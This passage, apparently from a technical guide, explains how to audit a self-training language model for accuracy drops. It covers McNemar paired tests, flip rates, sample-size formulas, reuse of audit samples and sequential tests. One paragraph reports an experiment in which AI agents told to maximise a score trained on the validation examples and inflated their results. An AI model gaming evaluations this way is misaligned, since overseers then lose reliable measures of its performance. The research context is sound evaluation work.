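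In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers on long-form text generation from conferences in 2024 and 2025. None of the papers used a power analysis to choose its sample size, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence levels. The median reported sample size was 170, with a range of 10 to 23,040, and 15% of papers gave none. With 170 independent labels, an audit's minimum detectable drop from 80% would be about 8 points, and the audit would catch a five-point drop about half the time.

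These studies mostly collected ratings or preferences, so their power figures do not transfer directly to right-or-wrong labels. Disagreement between raters adds noise to ratings, and *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that whether it was better to add items or collect more ratings per item depended on the measure. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many items people need to review.

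### Ruling out a drop

Accuracy may have fallen even when an audit finds no drop. Suppose 76 of 100 answers are correct, which is above the threshold of 72, so the auditors report no drop. The one-sided 95% Wilson lower limit is 68.3%, so the data are still compatible with a fall of more than 11 points.

To claim that the model has not become much worse, the auditors need a different test. They choose a margin, the largest drop they will accept, and then check whether the data exclude a drop that large. With a margin of five points and a baseline of 80%, the lower confidence limit for the new accuracy must be above 75%.

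| Correct answers | Lower 95% limit | Drop detected? | Five-point drop ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 of 100 | 68.3% | No | No |
| 70 of 100 | 62.0% | Yes | No |
| 795 of 1,000 | 77.3% | No | Yes |
| 1,560 of 2,000 | 76.4% | Yes | Yes |

*Invented results for a known baseline of 80%, with one-sided Wilson limits.*

In the last row, the model has almost certainly got worse, but by less than the auditors had decided to tolerate.

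This is the test behind the non-inferiority trials described earlier. Its null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by the margin or more, so the model counts as unacceptable until the data show otherwise. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, reverse this for clinical prediction models. Their null hypothesis is that performance has fallen by no more than the margin, and they raise an alarm only when the data show a larger fall. Otherwise they accept the null hypothesis. This prevents alarms over trivial declines, but it also means they would accept almost any model when the sample is small.

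With too few labels, a test for any drop accepts many models that have got worse, while a non-inferiority test rejects many that haven't. For example, with 100 labels, a test for any drop that fails a model at 72 or fewer correct answers passes an unchanged model 97% of the time, but it also passes a model that has fallen to 75% about 72% of the time. A non-inferiority test with a five-point margin requires at least 83 correct answers. It passes the model at 75% only 4% of the time, but it passes the unchanged model only 27% of the time. If a loop goes on training from each accepted version, rejecting a good version usually does less harm than accepting a bad one, although it can stall a loop that is working.

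The sample size for non-inferiority follows from the earlier argument with the two accuracies exchanged. If p_m is the accuracy at the margin (here 75%) and p is the true accuracy of the new version,

n = [ (z_a·√(p_m(1 − p_m)) + z_b·√(p(1 − p))) / (p − p_m) ]².

For a model that has not changed, this gives about 440 labels, close to the 418 needed to detect a five-point drop. If the baseline comes from an independent sample, each version of the model needs about 790 labels.

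The number of labels needed rises quickly if the model has slipped a little, because the denominator is the distance between the true accuracy and the margin. If the model has lost one point, the audit needs about 700 labels to show that the loss is less than five points. It needs about 1,250 if the model has lost two points, but only about 300 if the model has gained one. Self-training can lower accuracy by a fraction of a point per round, so an audit planned for no change would often have too few labels.

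Choosing the margin is a judgement about harm, which Dolin and colleagues leave to the application. The auditors have to set it before they see the labels, since a margin chosen afterwards could be wide enough to pass almost any result. They also have to fix the number of labels in advance, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look favourable invalidates the error rates of both tests.

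## Comparing two rounds on the same inputs

An audit that draws a separate sample for each model needs about 1,720 labels in the standard case. Part of the sampling error comes from one model getting easier inputs than the other by chance. A paired design removes that part by running the reference model and the new version on the same fresh inputs.

A flip is an input that exactly one of the two models gets right. It is a loss if only the earlier model is right and a gain if only the later model is. The flip rate is the share of inputs that are flips. If n inputs produce b losses and c gains, measured accuracy has fallen by (b − c)/n. Inputs that both models get right or both get wrong don't contribute to this difference.

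### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results of this kind in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use an exact, one-sided version of it to check whether a language model has degraded. If accuracy has not changed, a flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the losses behave like heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

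p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The auditors report a drop if p is at most 0.05.

Suppose an audit of 247 inputs finds 19 losses and 6 gains, so measured accuracy has fallen by 5.3 points. A run of 25 coin tosses gives 19 or more heads only 0.7% of the time, so the auditors report a drop. If they had found the same fall, from about 80%, between two separate samples of 247 inputs, the standard error would have been 3.8 points and the p-value about 8%, too high to report a drop.

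| Flips | Losses needed for an alarm | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No result is enough | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% |
| 25 | 18 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 59 | 4.4% |

*Thresholds for the exact one-sided test at the 5% level.*

An audit needs at least five flips to detect a drop, because four losses and no gains still give a p-value of 6.25%. With 50 inputs and a flip rate of 10%, 43% of audits would have fewer than five flips and could not detect a drop even if every flip were a loss.

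The test also tolerates flips caused by noise. The frozen control described earlier lost 120 problems and gained 100 without any training. The p-value is about 0.10, so the test raises no alarm.

### How many inputs a paired audit needs

To plan the audit, score each input 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 otherwise, so that the average score is the measured drop. If f is the flip rate and d the true drop, the score has variance f − d², which is close to f when the drop is small. The average over n inputs then has a standard error of about √(f/n). For the required false alarm rate and power, the true drop must be z_a + z_b standard errors, so

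d = (z_a + z_b)·√(f/n), which gives n = f × [(z_a + z_b)/d]².

| Flip rate | Inputs for a five-point drop | Judgements if people check both answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 124 | 248 |
| 10% | 247 | 494 |
| 20% | 495 | 990 |
| 35% | 866 | 1,732 |

*One-sided false alarm rate of 5%, power of 80%.*

The formula slightly underestimates the number of inputs needed when samples are small. At a flip rate of 10%, direct calculation shows that the exact test has about 77% power with 247 inputs and that reaching 80% takes about 270.

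The last row of the table covers the case where the two models succeed and fail independently. Their flip rate is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 35%, and pairing gains nothing. In practice, even unrelated models tend to fail on the same questions, which is why Miller describes the gain from pairing as free.

Pairing cannot remove the randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's earlier example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, an unchanged model that answers every question twice would get one answer right and the other wrong on a third of them. These mismatches raise the number of inputs needed to detect a drop.

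A drop equals the losses minus the gains, so it can never exceed the flip rate. At a flip rate of 5%, a five-point drop means every flip is a loss.

### How flip rates change with training

The flip rate depends on how far the new version has moved from the reference model. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) found that flips in compressed models rise with KL divergence, which measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the number of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of that divergence, so quadrupling the divergence about doubles the changes. The exact relationship varies with the model and the text, so auditors can't determine a flip rate from the divergence alone.

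Training can flip a large share of answers. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy before and after fine-tuning for 13 models, along with the share of questions each model lost. The gains and flip rates can be calculated from these figures. On MATH-500, the flip rates ranged from about 12% to 30%. S1.1-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, lost 10.2% of the questions and gained 10.0%, so its accuracy barely changed (from 65.0% to 64.8%). On OlympiadBench, a harder mathematics test, the same model's accuracy fell by 5.1 points with a flip rate of 19.7%, almost exactly the values in the third row of the table above.

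Flip rates were higher still on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at 28% to 39%. SmallThinker-3B's rate was 38.9%, close to the 42.5% expected if the two versions' successes were unrelated. These figures cover whole stages of fine-tuning, so a single round of self-training would probably flip fewer answers. Harmon and colleagues found few losses or gains when developers trained instruction-tuned models on small sets of reasoning examples, and mixed results with larger sets.

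Flips can also accumulate after accuracy has levelled off. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about images and text. Its accuracy stopped rising after about 100 steps, but the number of questions it had once solved and now failed kept growing through step 200. Some of that growth may come from the way the questions were counted, since each extra evaluation gives the model another chance to solve a question by luck and fail it later.

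A comparison with round 0 will therefore usually need more inputs than a comparison with the last accepted version. An audit that makes both comparisons needs enough inputs for the one with the higher flip rate. If 10% of inputs flip against the last accepted version and 20% flip against round 0, the first comparison needs 247 inputs and the second needs 495, so the audit needs 495.

### Small drops in compressed models

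Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried the test on quantized models. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which lets the model run with fewer resources but may make it perform worse. The researchers compared variants of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with the original on 25,282 items from six benchmarks.

They began with four changes that should not affect the answers: running the same model again, using different serving software, using one graphics processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor. Each change flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the items. Losses and gains nearly balanced each time, and the test reported no drop.

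| Model and change | Losses | Gains | Flip rate | Drop in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, older processor | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit floating point | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
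| 70B, 8-bit attention cache | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

*Selected results from Kübler and colleagues, with all benchmarks pooled. A negative drop is an improvement. The attention cache stores intermediate results for the text the model has already processed.*

The third and fourth rows have almost the same flip rate, but only the fourth has clearly more losses than gains. A high flip rate alone is therefore not evidence of damage. Kübler and colleagues use this pair to criticise a rule of thumb they take from Dutta and colleagues, which treats a flip rate of 5% or more as a sign of degradation. That rule would have rejected the 8-bit floating-point version, whose accuracy had not fallen.

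The team tested 13 compressed variants of four base models. The pooled test detected a drop in seven of them. Five variants passed every test, including three 8-bit versions of the 8B model, whose measured changes were at most 0.05 points.

The remaining variant, an 8B model with 8-bit weights, had a measured drop of only 0.11 points and passed the pooled test with a p-value of 0.21. But it failed two additional tests, one for damage to a single benchmark and one that combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. The team counts it as degraded because their rule is to do so if any of the three tests detects a drop. This rule catches more kinds of damage, but the false alarm rate can be as high as 15%.

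The smallest drop that the pooled test detected was 0.29 points, in the 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit attention cache. That comparison used 20,282 items because the team left out the MATH benchmark, where a parsing problem had pushed even the original model's score close to zero. This is also the weakest of the seven pooled detections, much less certain than those of the larger drops. Even if none of the 17 changed models had degraded, at least one would have a p-value of 0.025 or lower about a third of the time.

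In another 70B variant, accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. The drop was much smaller when the team spot-checked the same model in different software, so they suspect a bug in the serving program. Auditors should run both versions on the same software and hardware, or they may blame training for a fault in the serving program.

The flip rates of quantized models are a poor guide for planning an audit of a self-training loop, even though quantization and a training round both produce a slightly altered copy of a model. Quantization only approximates the original calculations, and its flips tend to fall on questions where the original was nearly undecided. Training pushes a model towards particular answers, so it can shift the answers to a whole group of related questions in one direction, and the next round builds on the result. The one variant that had also gone through further training, a pruned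 8B model, flipped 21% of the items.

The test is also valid for trained models as long as the inputs are independent. If they are not, auditors can apply the clustered standard errors described earlier to the paired differences.

When an audit uses grades instead of right-or-wrong labels, or averages several answers to each question, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. They subtract the two models' scores on each input, randomly flip the signs of the differences many times, and count how often the resulting average is at least as large as the real one. For a quantized model scored on text overlap with reference answers, the test gave a p-value of 0.0014. Converting the scores to right or wrong first raised the p-value to 0.047, because the conversion discards information about the size of each change.

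### Labelling only the disagreements

If both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the input can't be a flip. Auditors who can compare answers automatically need human labels only where the answers differ. If 10% differ, an audit of 247 inputs leaves about 25 for people to judge. Each of these needs one judgement if people name the correct answer, as on a multiple-choice question, or two if they check each version's answer separately, for a total of about 50.

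Two different answers can both be wrong, so the flip rate may be lower than the share of answers that differ. If it is, the sample size of 247 is more than enough. But labels on disagreements measure only the change in accuracy, not accuracy itself, and they miss any mistake that both versions share.

Comparing answers before anyone labels them also helps with planning. If the versions differ on only 3% of a large pool of inputs, a five-point drop on such inputs is practically impossible, so the auditors can rule it out without labels. They can also keep drawing inputs until they have a set number of disagreements. This does not bias the test, because a disagreement alone does not show which version is right. On yes-or-no questions, where every disagreement is a flip, 23 disagreements are enough for the standard case at a 10% flip rate. An alarm at 16 or more losses then has a false alarm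 rate of 4.7% and a power of 80%.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built this idea into a system that tests each new version of a model before developers adopt it. In their example, the measured difference in accuracy must be within one percentage point of the true difference with 99.99% probability, which is far more certainty than the standard case requires. With Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of scores in a fixed range, estimating even one model's accuracy this reliably takes more than 46,000 labels.

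The team reduced this number by using the fact that successive versions mostly agree. If the versions differ on at most a share q of inputs, the score of 1, −1 or 0 defined earlier has an average square of at most q. Bennett's inequality, which takes account of such low variation, then limits the probability that the measured difference is wrong by more than ε to

2·exp(−n·q·h(ε/q)), where h(u) = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u) − u.

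Let α be the total probability of failure that the users will accept. The system reserves half of it for a preliminary check, on unlabelled inputs, that the versions really do differ on no more than a share q. Setting the bound equal to the other half gives

n = ln(4/α) / [q·h(ε/q)].

For q = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, n is about 21,900 inputs. Only a tenth of them need labels, which gives the team's figure of 2,188 labels for each new version. Testing several versions on the same inputs requires a larger sample.

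Most of the gap between 25 and 2,188 labels comes from the stricter guarantee. Going from five points to one multiplies the number of labels by 25, and the higher reliability multiplies it by about 2.7. Bennett's inequality requires a third more labels than the normal approximation, but its guarantee holds at any sample size. Renggli and colleagues estimate that labelling 2,188 items takes three hours at five seconds each. An expert checking a medical answer or a proof would need far longer.

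They also applied the system to eight versions of a model that classified the emotion in short messages. Successive versions differed on at most 10% of their predictions. The 5,509 available test items were enough to measure each change to within two points with 99.8% reliability, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 items.

### Free-form answers

Automatic comparison works well when the answer is a letter, a number or a category. Two written explanations of the same diagnosis rarely match word for word, even when they are equally correct. If 90% of the answers to 247 inputs differ in wording, people have to judge about 222 pairs, or 444 answers. Pairing still requires fewer labels than the 1,720 needed for separate samples, but labelling only the disagreements saves almost nothing more.

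For mathematics problems, software can extract the final answers and compare them. Treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different only gives people an unnecessary pair to judge, but treating "5 mg" and "0.5 mg" as equal makes the audit miss a possible flip. If the software misses a fifth of losses and a fifth of gains, the audit needs a quarter more inputs but has no extra false alarms. If it misses mainly losses, it can hide a real drop. The software should therefore pass doubtful pairs to people, and auditors can check it by having people judge a random sample of the pairs it matched. If the audit also covers reasoning, comparing answers is not enough, because one solution can reach the same number by a good argument and another by a bad one.

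Changes in answer format cause a related problem. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on programming data answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the option's letter, or put the answer inside code. Grading software may count such an answer as a loss even though a person would accept it. The auditors have to decide beforehand whether a correct answer in the wrong format counts as correct.

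Written-out answers also seem to flip more often. When Kübler and colleagues ran the unchanged 8B model again, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, where the model writes out a solution. With the 8-bit attention cache, 7.2% of answers flipped in the main experiment on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but 15.5% flipped in a version that made the model generate its answers. If the flip rate doubles, detecting the same drop takes twice as many inputs.

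## Fresh and reused audit samples

A paired audit can draw new inputs in every round or reuse the inputs from the last one. Reusing them requires fewer new labels, because people have already judged the reference model's answers and only need to judge the new version's. In the standard case, with a flip rate of 10%, this halves the number of judgements from 494 to 247. But a sample becomes less reliable once its results have influenced the self-training loop.

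### How reuse makes a model look better

Reusing audit inputs can inflate the score because people act on audit results. They keep one version, discard another or change a training setting. Each result depends partly on the model's accuracy and partly on luck, because a version may do better on these particular inputs than it would on others. The versions people keep are therefore luckier than average, and versions trained from them can inherit some of that luck. Their scores on the same inputs then tend to exceed their population accuracy. Fresh inputs remove this bias because nobody has selected a version for doing well on them. If nobody acts on the results, reuse doesn't cause this bias.

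Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the effect on pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (data kept back for testing), each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Yet when they picked 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier, it scored over 63% on the holdout set.

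In an audit, the bias can hide a real drop. Suppose a round of training produces 20 candidate versions, all with accuracy down from 80% to 75%. The team scores them on the 418 inputs of the standard case and keeps the best. If any two candidates differ in correctness on 10% of inputs, the winner's expected score on that sample is about 77%. This is just above the alarm threshold of 76.8%, so an audit on the same inputs detects the drop only about 45% of the time. An audit on 418 fresh inputs would detect it 80% of the time.

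Reuse can also cause false alarms. If the reference model was selected for its high score on these same inputs, that score is partly luck. An equally accurate new version may not score as luckily, so it can appear to have got worse.

### Audited inputs in the training data

A more direct problem arises when the audited inputs enter the training data. If the loop takes its prompts from the same pool as the audit, the model trains on its own answers to the audited inputs. Someone may also add the auditors' corrected answers to the training set, because expert labels are expensive and these already exist.

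Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested two ways of reusing a validation set with AI agents that developed models for eight tasks. When the agents saw only their validation scores, those scores stayed close to the held-out scores, even over several hundred attempts. In another experiment, the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. The team deliberately made overfitting easy, in some tasks by using small validation sets or wrong labels, so this rate is not an estimate of how often overfitting happens in ordinary work.

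Test questions can also leak into a model's training data before self-training begins. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 38.2% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that a model saw the questions in pre-training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on a public mathematics benchmark and a newly written equivalent. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

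Statistical corrections for reuse assume that the loop receives only audit results, so they don't protect against leakage. Auditors have to set aside the audit inputs, and other questions from the same sources, before the loop generates any data.

### What one pass or fail reveals

Renggli and colleagues calculated how large a sample must be to stay valid when developers learn only whether each version passed. Even a pass or fail result gives developers some information about the sample, because a version near the threshold may pass or fail depending on which inputs the auditors drew.

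If the developers' next choice depends on the sample only through the results so far, each history of results leads to one particular next model. Each evaluation has two possible results, so there are 2^H possible histories after H evaluations. One could therefore, in principle, list every model the process might produce before drawing the sample. A guarantee that covers the whole list also covers the models the developers actually submit, however they use the feedback.

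The union bound provides such a guarantee. It limits the probability that at least one estimate fails to the sum of the separate failure probabilities. If the total may not exceed δ and the list contains M models, each may fail with probability δ/M. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

n = [ln M + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest permitted error. Without feedback, M is simply the number of evaluations, H. With feedback, M is at most 2^H.

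| Permitted error | No feedback | Pass/fail feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
| 2.5 points | 10,141 | 25,113 |
| 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |

*Labels needed to check one model's accuracy in each of 32 evaluations with 99.99% reliability overall, from Renggli and colleagues.*

The number of histories doubles with every round, but the sample size depends only on the logarithm of that number, so each extra round adds about 139 labels at a five-point tolerance. Drawing a fresh sample for each of the 32 evaluations, with the same overall guarantee, would take 2,536 labels per evaluation, or about 81,000 in total. Under a guarantee this strict, one large reused sample needs far fewer labels than 32 fresh ones.

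The sample can be smaller if the auditors retire it the first time a version fails. Every earlier result must then have been a pass, so only one history can precede each evaluation and 2,536 labels are enough. SparseValidate, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, extends this idea to allow a limited number of failures. If the auditors retire the sample at its second failure, the list contains 528 models, and the formula gives about 3,100 labels. This approach suits a loop whose versions usually pass, but in a bad run the auditors may have to replace the sample within a few rounds.

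### Why the guarantee needs so many labels

These numbers are far larger than the 418 labels in the standard case, and a five-point tolerance is too loose to match that case. Separating 80% from 75% with a threshold halfway between them requires an error below 2.5 points, which takes 25,113 labels with feedback. Most of the difference comes from requirements other than reuse.

| Requirement, each added to those above | Labels |
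|---|---|
| Standard case, one audit | 418 |
| Power of 95% instead of 80% | 751 |
| Hoeffding's inequality instead of the normal approximation | 2,397 |
| Reliability of 99.99% instead of 95% | 7,369 |
| 32 evaluations with pass/fail feedback | 25,113 |

*Calculated from the formulas above, for accuracies of 80% and 75%.*

A power calculation applies to one model chosen before the sample, and it allows a drop to be missed in one audit out of five. The bound has to hold for any accuracy, with almost no failures, and for every history at once. Covering every history multiplies the sample by 3.4, which is probably too cautious for most loops. It allows for a developer who uses every result to fit the sample, and it treats the errors on all 2^32 histories as if they never overlapped, although in practice successive versions make many of the same mistakes. *Sequential algorithmic modification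 with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard correction as overly conservative when versions are highly correlated or most changes are improvements.

Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 evaluations reasonable, but they assume that a label takes only two seconds.

### Releasing less information

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues limits what developers learn from each evaluation. In one version, Thresholdout, a program keeps the holdout set and compares each model's holdout score with its training score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels,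 Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy.

A self-training loop may have no training score based on true labels, but the proof allows any initial estimate in its place, so auditors could use the loop's own score. They want to find any large gap between that score and the holdout score. The sample size is an obstacle, though, because the theorem requires about 4.8 million labels for 32 queries, a five-point tolerance, 95% reliability and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used less demanding settings in their experiment and did not intend the proof's values for direct use.

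In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. When a new submission beats the best score so far by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one. To test the rule, they submitted random guesses at 4,000 hidden labels, kept those that scored well and combined them by majority vote. The combined guesses got a strongly inflated score on an ordinary leaderboard, but the Ladder's bias was small.

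The Ladder is a poor fit for an audit because it shows only the best score so far. If accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, the published score stays at 80%. The Ladder may also fail at the sample sizes auditors can afford, since *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting on small samples.

Detailed feedback weakens this kind of protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks with random rules that sent each question to one of two models, then combined the successful rules into a final submission. When they saw only new record overall scores, the final submission falsely ranked first in 48.5% of trials on average. The rate rose to 95.2% when they also saw task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every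 task. The attacks used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, far more than the number of rounds in a typical loop, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem. Still, auditors who report accuracy for many groups of inputs should expect to replace the sample sooner than those who report only pass or fail.

### How much harm reuse has done in practice

Years of reuse have damaged large benchmarks less than the worst-case theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet set, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Gains on the old test sets corresponded to larger gains on the new ones, which would be surprising if researchers had merely fitted the old images. The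 paper attributes the lower scores to slightly harder images.

Bertran and colleagues report that Roelofs and colleagues also found little overfitting in more than one hundred Kaggle competitions. In Bertran and colleagues' own experiments, the agents did as well or slightly better when they learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. With this feedback, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points on five classification tasks.

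Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Another explanation, which Bertran and colleagues credit to Mania and colleagues, is that competing models make similar predictions, so choosing the highest-scoring one rewards luck less. However, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites evidence that automated searches for good training settings can substantially overfit a validation set.

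This evidence is less reassuring for audits of a few hundred labels, where chance affects scores more. Bertran and colleagues' validation sets for classification contained 5,000 to 50,000 examples. Choosing the best of the 20 candidates described earlier would inflate the score by about 0.6 points with 5,000 inputs, compared with 2.0 points with 418.

### Keeping samples fresh without losing the comparison

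Fresh samples make scores vary more between rounds. If an unchanged model answers two separate samples of 418 inputs, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 2.8 points. If both rounds use the same inputs and the flip rate is 10%, the standard error is 1.5 points. New inputs may also be harder than old ones, as in the ImageNet experiment, where unchanged models lost more than ten points.

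The most direct remedy is to rerun the reference model on the new inputs, which restores the paired comparison. This requires the team to keep a working copy of that model.

A rotating panel replaces part of the sample each round. Suppose the auditors replace half of it. The retained half gives a paired comparison with the previous round, and the replaced half gives a comparison between separate samples. Weighting each half by its precision gives the difference a variance of

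1 / [(n/2)/0.10 + (n/2)/0.3475] ≈ 0.155/n,

where 0.10 is the flip rate and 0.3475 is the summed variance for separate samples. The standard case then needs about 384 inputs per round.

| Design | Inputs per round | New judgements per round | Earlier audits using an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sample, compared with the last one | 860 | 860 | 0 |
| New sample, reference model rerun | 247 | 494 | 0 |
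| Panel with half replaced | 384 | 384 | 0 or 1 |
| Same sample every round | 247 | 247 | All |

*Standard case with a flip rate of 10% between consecutive versions, if people judge every answer. The figures for reused inputs ignore selection bias.*

The panel needs about a fifth fewer judgements than rerunning the reference model, but the retained half carries 78% of the weight in the estimate. If the team chose a version because it scored well on those inputs, most of the resulting bias remains. After two rounds, the panel also has no inputs in common with round 0, so a paired comparison with the original model requires rerunning that model. When software can find the disagreements, rerunning the reference model takes only about 50 judgements and avoids both problems. The panel is more useful for free-form answers, especially if the old model is no longer available.

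A third option is a sealed set, which the auditors open only rarely. Kaggle does this with its private leaderboard. In one competition that Blum and Hardt studied, 3,600 test items determined the public scores during the contest and another 8,400 determined the final ranking. In a self-training loop, a sealed set could show whether frequent audits on reused inputs have become too favourable, but it would detect damage late. For free-form answers, the auditors can seal the inputs in advance but have to pay for new judgements each time they open the set.

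In theory, using the same audit set a few times requires few extra labels. At a five-point tolerance and 99.99% reliability, one evaluation needs 1,843 labels, and three with pass/fail feedback need 2,258 in total. When a sample reaches its limit, ease.ml/ci requires a new one and lets the developers use the old one for development. A self-training team can also use retired audit labels for development or training, as long as no later audit uses those inputs.

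## Stopping an audit early

All the tests described so far fix the number of labels in advance. But labels arrive gradually, and auditors who have seen eight losses and no gains after 80 inputs may see little point in paying for another 190. They can stop there and keep the 5% false alarm rate only if they use a test designed for early stopping.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose the auditors collect labels in five equal batches, run an ordinary 5% test on all the labels so far after each batch, and stop at the first significant result. Each test gives an unchanged model another chance to fail through bad luck, and the audit then ends before more labels could reverse the result. The false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14% for a two-sided test and 13% for a one-sided one. It stays below 25%, the sum of the five 5% rates, because each test reuses the labels from earlier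 ones.

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often repeated testing produces false positives, and R-bloggers' *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) roughly reproduced their results for yes-or-no outcomes by simulation. The false-positive rate rises with the number of looks. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks raise a 5% rate to nearly 20%. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives 26.1% for an experimenter who tests after every observation.

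With no limit on the number of observations, a false alarm is practically certain. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) notes that Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954, and cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

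### Group-sequential designs

The simplest correction is a stricter threshold at each look. For ten looks, McPherson found that a threshold of 1.07% keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look, about 1.7% for a one-sided test with five looks. With five looks, its maximum sample is about a quarter larger than that of a fixed-size test with the same power. The O'Brien-Fleming design starts with a very strict threshold and ends close to the ordinary one, so it stops early less often but loses little power if the audit runs to its full length.

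These designs guarantee the false alarm rate over all the planned looks. They assume that the inputs are independent, that the test statistic is roughly normal, and that the auditors choose the number of looks beforehand. Normality is doubtful in a small paired audit, because at a flip rate of 10%, a first look after 60 inputs would have only about six flips to test.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control. It compares two specific hypotheses after every observation. In the standard case with a flip rate of 10%, a five-point drop means losses on 7.5% of inputs and gains on 2.5%, so 75% of flips are losses, compared with 50% if accuracy has not changed.

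The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed flips are if 75% of flips are losses than if 50% are. Each loss multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each gain multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Under Wald's rule, with a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%, the auditor stops and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 0.8/0.05 = 16, or stops and passes the model when it falls to 0.2/0.95 ≈ 0.21.

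On average, the test stops after about 15 flips (roughly 150 inputs) if the drop is real and about 9 flips (roughly 90 inputs) if nothing has changed. The fixed-size test needs about 27 flips. The two averages ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last flip carries the ratio past a threshold, so the real averages are slightly higher. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average in these two cases.

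The guarantee is limited because it depends on the share of flips that are losses. When that share is 62.5%, the test passes the model in nearly two-thirds of audits. Such a model has lost only 2.5 points at a flip rate of 10%, but five points at a flip rate of 20%. Auditors who misjudge the flip rate can therefore pass a model they meant to catch.

### An e-process on flips

An e-process needs only an upper threshold. The auditors start its value at 1, multiply it by 1.5 for each loss and by 0.5 for each gain, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. They may check the value after every label and stop at any time.

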